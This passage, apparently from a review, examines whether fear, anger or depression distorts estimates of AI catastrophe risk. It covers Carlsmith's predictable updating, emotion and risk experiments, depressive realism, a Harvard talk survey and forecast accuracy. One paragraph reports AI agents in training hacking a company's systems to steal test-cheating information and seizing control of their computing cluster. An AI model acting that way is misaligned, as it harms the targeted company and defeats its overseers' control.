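You can also check the arguments directly. If you judge an experiment's result to be twice as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, your probability that the risk is high should rise from 10% to about 18%, however upset the person who sent it to you was. Valentine fairly answers that fear may determine which arguments get emphasized. Ten sound arguments for danger are weaker evidence if frightened people picked them out of twenty that pointed both ways, so checking has to include a search for what they left out.

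### Would 2028 settle it?

Valentine suggested that if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in June 2025, dire and getting more dire, people should seriously consider that the feeling was coming from themselves. He called this a collective stop-loss order, after investors' standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

Commenters thought Valentine had picked the wrong year. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period for very powerful AI, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of them. A more basic objection is that little change by 2028 would suggest AI is taking longer, but would tell us almost nothing about how dangerous it will be when it arrives. Valentine replied that he was asking what people would expect to observe if distress was driving the talk of doom, rather than asking about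 timelines. He feared that a later date would just give them longer to avoid looking. He did suggest that a frightened community's predicted dates should keep turning out to be too early, though he considered this a slow and noisy sign.

Someone in the discussion had wondered if the dates in the scenario *AI 2027* were chosen to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, said he had sincerely believed them. His timelines had since lengthened by about a year, to a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and he had found this really nice psychologically. The norm allows estimates to affect feelings in this way, though one man's account can't rule out that feelings also affect estimates.

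The situation in December 2026 looks quite different from that of June 2025. Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in training, without any human knowing, hacked into a billion-dollar company's production systems to steal information that would help them cheat on tests. One group of agents also took full control of the OpenAI computing cluster it ran on. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, another personal account from 2026, identifies the company as Hugging Face and notes that *AI 2027* had placed the discovery of comparable abilities in early 2027.

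Those intrusions didn't come from anyone's childhood, so people can weigh them as evidence about AI without trusting anyone's mood. They are also slight evidence against the idea that fear makes people's forecasts too early. But they don't show why people were alarmed in 2025, since someone can be frightened for bad reasons and still be right. Valentine's question about the source of the alarm is still open, and his 2028 test now looks unlikely to settle it, because its condition will probably not be met.

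### Expecting to be frightened later

Valentine mostly treats fear as a distortion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had a different problem. The arguments worried him, but he felt no visceral fear. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed. Later, when he took it seriously, he asked someone how to imagine AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives". For some years he took his lack of visceral fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

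In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) explains why he now gives that sign less weight. He had expected AI to improve quickly, but when it did, he still felt surprised at a gut level. Similarly, a young soldier can know that a war will be horrible and still be unprepared for the trenches. In such cases, the gut reaction is a delayed response to what the person already knew, which the estimate should have included from the start.

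His example uses GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time. Suppose you are 80% sure it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But before the release the frightening case feels unreal, so you might guess that you would put doom at only 20% in that case. That gives 18% today, and if the model does turn out to be scary smart, you jump to 50%, even though you had expected that result.

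Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. These estimates implied that if he ever faced such systems, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%, but he realized that he expected to be much more scared than that.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a similar case. Its writer found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, but later settled on a p(doom) of 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and scoffed at the idea of an AI escaping during a test. After the Hugging Face incident, the writer concluded that the low figure had come partly from wanting an emotionally tolerable position. Some of the change was ordinary learning, since the writer hadn't expected the incident. The rest came from recognizing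 that a feeling had been holding the estimate down, which is the reverse of what Valentine describes.

There is a limit to how much more worried anyone should expect to become. Your credence today has to equal the average credence you expect to hold later. If you are at 1% and think there is a 60% chance that you will one day be at 2% or more, that average is at least 1.2%, so your 1% is too low. In general, the chance that your credence will ever grow to x times its present size can't exceed 1 in x. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, so he should have given himself at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling as low as 99%.

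The norm allows small predictable increases in an estimate. Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being deadly. Your risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. You expect not to see one, so you expect your estimate to rise to 10%. A rise to 50% would need some other explanation. Carlsmith also thinks that evidence should generally move people towards the truth. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* objected that if the waterfall is at the very end, every quiet mile makes you less worried until you go over. Carlsmith grants in the essay that some AI risks could be like this, with things looking fairly fine until they suddenly aren't.

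Expecting to be more afraid later is a reason to raise an estimate now only if the later fear deserves trust. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a flying phobia who knows that once on board they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because they would feel the same terror on a safe plane. With AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen much more, and he would trust that self equally if it were less afraid. So a person who expects to be more alarmed in a few years should ask why they aren't already. If they expect to learn nothing surprising in the meantime, either today's estimate is too low or the later alarm will be unreliable, like the fear of the person with the phobia.

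## What experiments, surveys and forecasts show

In a 1983 study of how mood affects risk estimates, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a short newspaper-style story about a tragedy, then asked how common various dangers were. People who read the story gave higher estimates for a wide range of dangers, and the increase was no larger for dangers that resembled the one in the story. A happy story lowered the estimates by a similar amount. One stranger's death is almost no evidence about how many people die in floods, so these readers were breaking the norm against letting mood affect estimates, presumably without noticing.

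This effect seems to depend on which bad mood a person is in, so lowering every gloomy person's estimate may not correct for it.

### Frightened people and angry people

In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic risk estimates and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to the sense of uncertainty and lack of control that comes with fear, and the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger.

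They ran four experiments. In the first, people chose between a disease program with a guaranteed result and a gamble. In the second, 601 people judged how likely various events were in their own lives compared with other people's. The third compared ambiguous events with clear-cut ones. These three relied on how fearful or angry people generally were. Only the fourth induced the emotions, which is necessary to show that they caused the estimates.

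By March 2022 the paper had nearly 5,000 citations, but Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) knew of no published direct replication. Some of its results had also fallen just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with p values of 0.055 and 0.08. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, they repeated the first three experiments with 780 Americans online. The theory held up for optimism in general, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but failed for choices between safe and risky options and for optimism about negative events. Chambers (2024) summed up the results in the title *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, and one of the reviewers called the replication partially successful.

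Human extinction is extremely negative, and whether AI will cause it is highly ambiguous, so it's hard to say which half of the replication applies to p(doom). Lu and colleagues also left out the fourth experiment, because they thought it better to confirm the associations before inducing emotions in a well-controlled lab.

They added hope, which the original experiments had left out. Hope is pleasant, but like fear it comes with uncertainty and a lack of control, so the theory implied that hopeful people would judge ambiguous events much as fearful people do. The data didn't support this, which is a problem for the theory. But the result doesn't show that hope has no effect on estimates, and the reviewer wanted further tests to establish how small any effect must be.

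Across 68 samples with 9,544 people, fear and anxiety had an average correlation of about 0.22 with avoiding risks and judging them to be higher. If fear were related just as strongly to p(doom) estimates in a group where those estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, someone one standard deviation more fearful than average would give an estimate about 5.5 points higher. That difference would be worth correcting, but it is far too small to explain the gap between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates.

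The effect of a feeling on risk estimates may depend on whether the feeling is about the danger itself. In eight experiments with 5,336 people, anger about a threat made it seem riskier, while anger about something unrelated made it seem less risky. If this carries over to AI, being angry at AI companies might raise someone's p(doom), while being angry at their landlord might lower it.

I wouldn't rely heavily on any of these numbers. The participants were mostly ordinary people judging familiar risks, and the moods that experimenters induce are brief. Someone who has read about AI risk for ten years may have arguments that keep their estimate steady on a bad day. They may also have been afraid for those ten years, and no experiment of this kind lasts long enough to show how that affects their estimate.

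### Are depressed people more realistic?

Ruby worries that depression makes people's predictions gloomier, but according to a popular theory, depressed people see the world more accurately than others. If so, a depressed researcher's high p(doom) might deserve extra weight.

The theory, known as depressive realism, goes back to a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson of 288 undergraduates, half of them depressed. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review posted on LessWrong, describes how the students could press a button that might or might not affect whether a light came on. Depressed students judged their influence fairly accurately, while the others tended to think they had more control than they did. This is a narrow finding about how people judge their own control over a light, and applying it to forecasts about the fate of humanity is a big extrapolation.

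Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues tried in 2022 to replicate the finding that depressed people are more realistic, using 246 online workers and 134 students. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes how each person chose over 40 rounds whether to press a button, saw whether a light came on, and then estimated how much control they had. The button gave some people partial control and others none. Among the online workers, the more depressed people overestimated their control, though anxiety may explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference. Depression also had no effect on how well people guessed their own scores on an intelligence test.

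Alloy objected that the team had repeated only one of her four experiments, the one with the least robust findings. But she also rejected the popular version of the theory, saying in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* that "it simply isn't true that depressed people are more accurate" about the world in general. She thinks the effect appears only under certain conditions.

Across pooled studies, depression has a tiny effect on accuracy of judgment, and the direction of that effect has changed between meta-analyses. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 studies and 7,305 people, quoted in the LessWrong review, found a very slight advantage for depressed people (d = −0.07). Both groups were too positive on average, but the depressed group was less so. *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026) pooled 151 samples with 33,043 people and found a very slight disadvantage (g = 0.09).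 If you picked one depressed and one non-depressed person at random, an effect of that size means the depressed person would be less accurate about 52 or 53 times in 100.

The average combines tasks with different results. Yeung and colleagues found that depressed people were more likely to outperform non-depressed people when judging their own control, on complex problems, and on questions about themselves. They were more likely to do worse on simple tasks and on questions that weren't about them. Estimating p(doom) is complex, which should favor depressed people, but it's mostly not about the person making the estimate, which should put them at a disadvantage.

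In the closest thing here to a real forecasting test, Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz had people predict results at the 2010 World Cup, and the more depressed forecasters were less accurate. According to the LessWrong review, this was mainly because they paid too little attention to base rates, especially for rare events, so gloom alone doesn't explain their mistake. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI could overlook the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and the resulting estimate would look like pessimism. The study covers only one tournament, though, and can't show that depression caused the errors.

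### What moved the audience at Harvard?

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

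About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies could carry on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% in the first survey to 70% in the second.

The large change in the median over one evening comes partly from the answer format. People chose between ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so a few changed answers can move the median from one midpoint to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

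People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Either arguments or fear could explain this pattern. Newcomers hadn't heard the arguments before, and people who have lived with the idea for years are less likely to be shaken by hearing it again. The drop among experts comes from just two people.

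Kestin and Soares think the changes reflect real updating, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. If Lerner and Keltner are right that fear makes things feel uncertain, the added confidence is slight evidence against fear as the cause. But people can also become more confident because a speaker sounds sure or because everyone around them seems to agree.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the hypothesis that people who changed their answers were more likely to raise them than lower them, compared with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the rise wasn't chance, but it doesn't show what caused it. Everyone heard the arguments, the speaker's tone and the audience's reactions together, nobody recorded how the listeners felt, and there was no comparison group. Some people may also have felt pressure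 to give a higher number after a talk arguing for one, although the survey was anonymous.

To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of emotion, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the same arguments presented in a flat or a frightening way, and measure their fear before and after. If the frightening version raised probability estimates more, the extra rise would have to come from the presentation.

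The audience was also unusual to begin with. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of about 16% on a similar question without the assumption that companies carry on unimpeded. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably more worried than most, and may respond to the talk differently.

### Familiarity as a rival to temperament

People may disagree so much about AI risk because of what they have read rather than because of their moods. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and only about a tenth worked on AI safety.

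Many respondents didn't know the basic ideas behind the worry about AI catastrophe. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew this idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

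Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. That may be right, but people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come first. An anxious temperament could even cause both. And a correlation of −0.23 leaves about 95% of the variation in answers unexplained, so familiarity doesn't leave temperament with nothing to do. (The correlation with fear in the psychology experiments was about the same size, though it comes from very different questions.)

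The Harvard results don't fully match Field's either. Before the talk, people who knew more about AI risk did not give noticeably different estimates from people who knew less, but after it they gave lower ones. This may be because nearly everyone there was already concerned, so familiarity could make little difference.

Field also randomly assigned participants one of four readings, which made the study closer to an experiment than the Harvard event was. One reading was a vivid, emotional passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants' views barely changed, and they changed about as much after the WIRED article as after the Aschenbrenner passage.

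This is some evidence against the idea that a frightening story easily changes an expert's mind. But only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large difference. The passages also made different arguments, so they varied in more than emotion. Despite its title, Field's paper reports ratings of agreement with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", not probabilities of doom. Like Kestin and Soares, Field didn't measure mood.

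### Did alarm inflate the forecasts?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much, and they have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. These results are mostly the opposite of what you might expect if alarm led the people giving the loudest warnings to exaggerate how fast AI would progress.

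Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but they had reached 94% by September.

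Anyone who dismissed short timelines as panic should be embarrassed by this record, but it's weaker evidence about mood than it looks. Todd compared groups by expertise, not by how frightened they were. The misses also aren't independent, because faster AI progress than expected could by itself explain most of them. And a frightened forecaster could look good in a period like this just by guessing high.

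More importantly, a forecast of AI progress covers only part of an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that dangerously powerful AI will exist by 2035, and a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. Their p(doom) for that period is 10%, ignoring other routes to disaster. If they raise the 50% to 80% because of Todd's results, their p(doom) becomes 16%. But despair could distort the 20% most, and Todd's scoring doesn't test that number. Despair could have pushed it up from 10% even if their forecasts of revenue and test scores were excellent.

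The forecasts of smaller AI disasters that Tetlock works with would be a better check, especially if the forecasters also filled in a mood questionnaire the same day.
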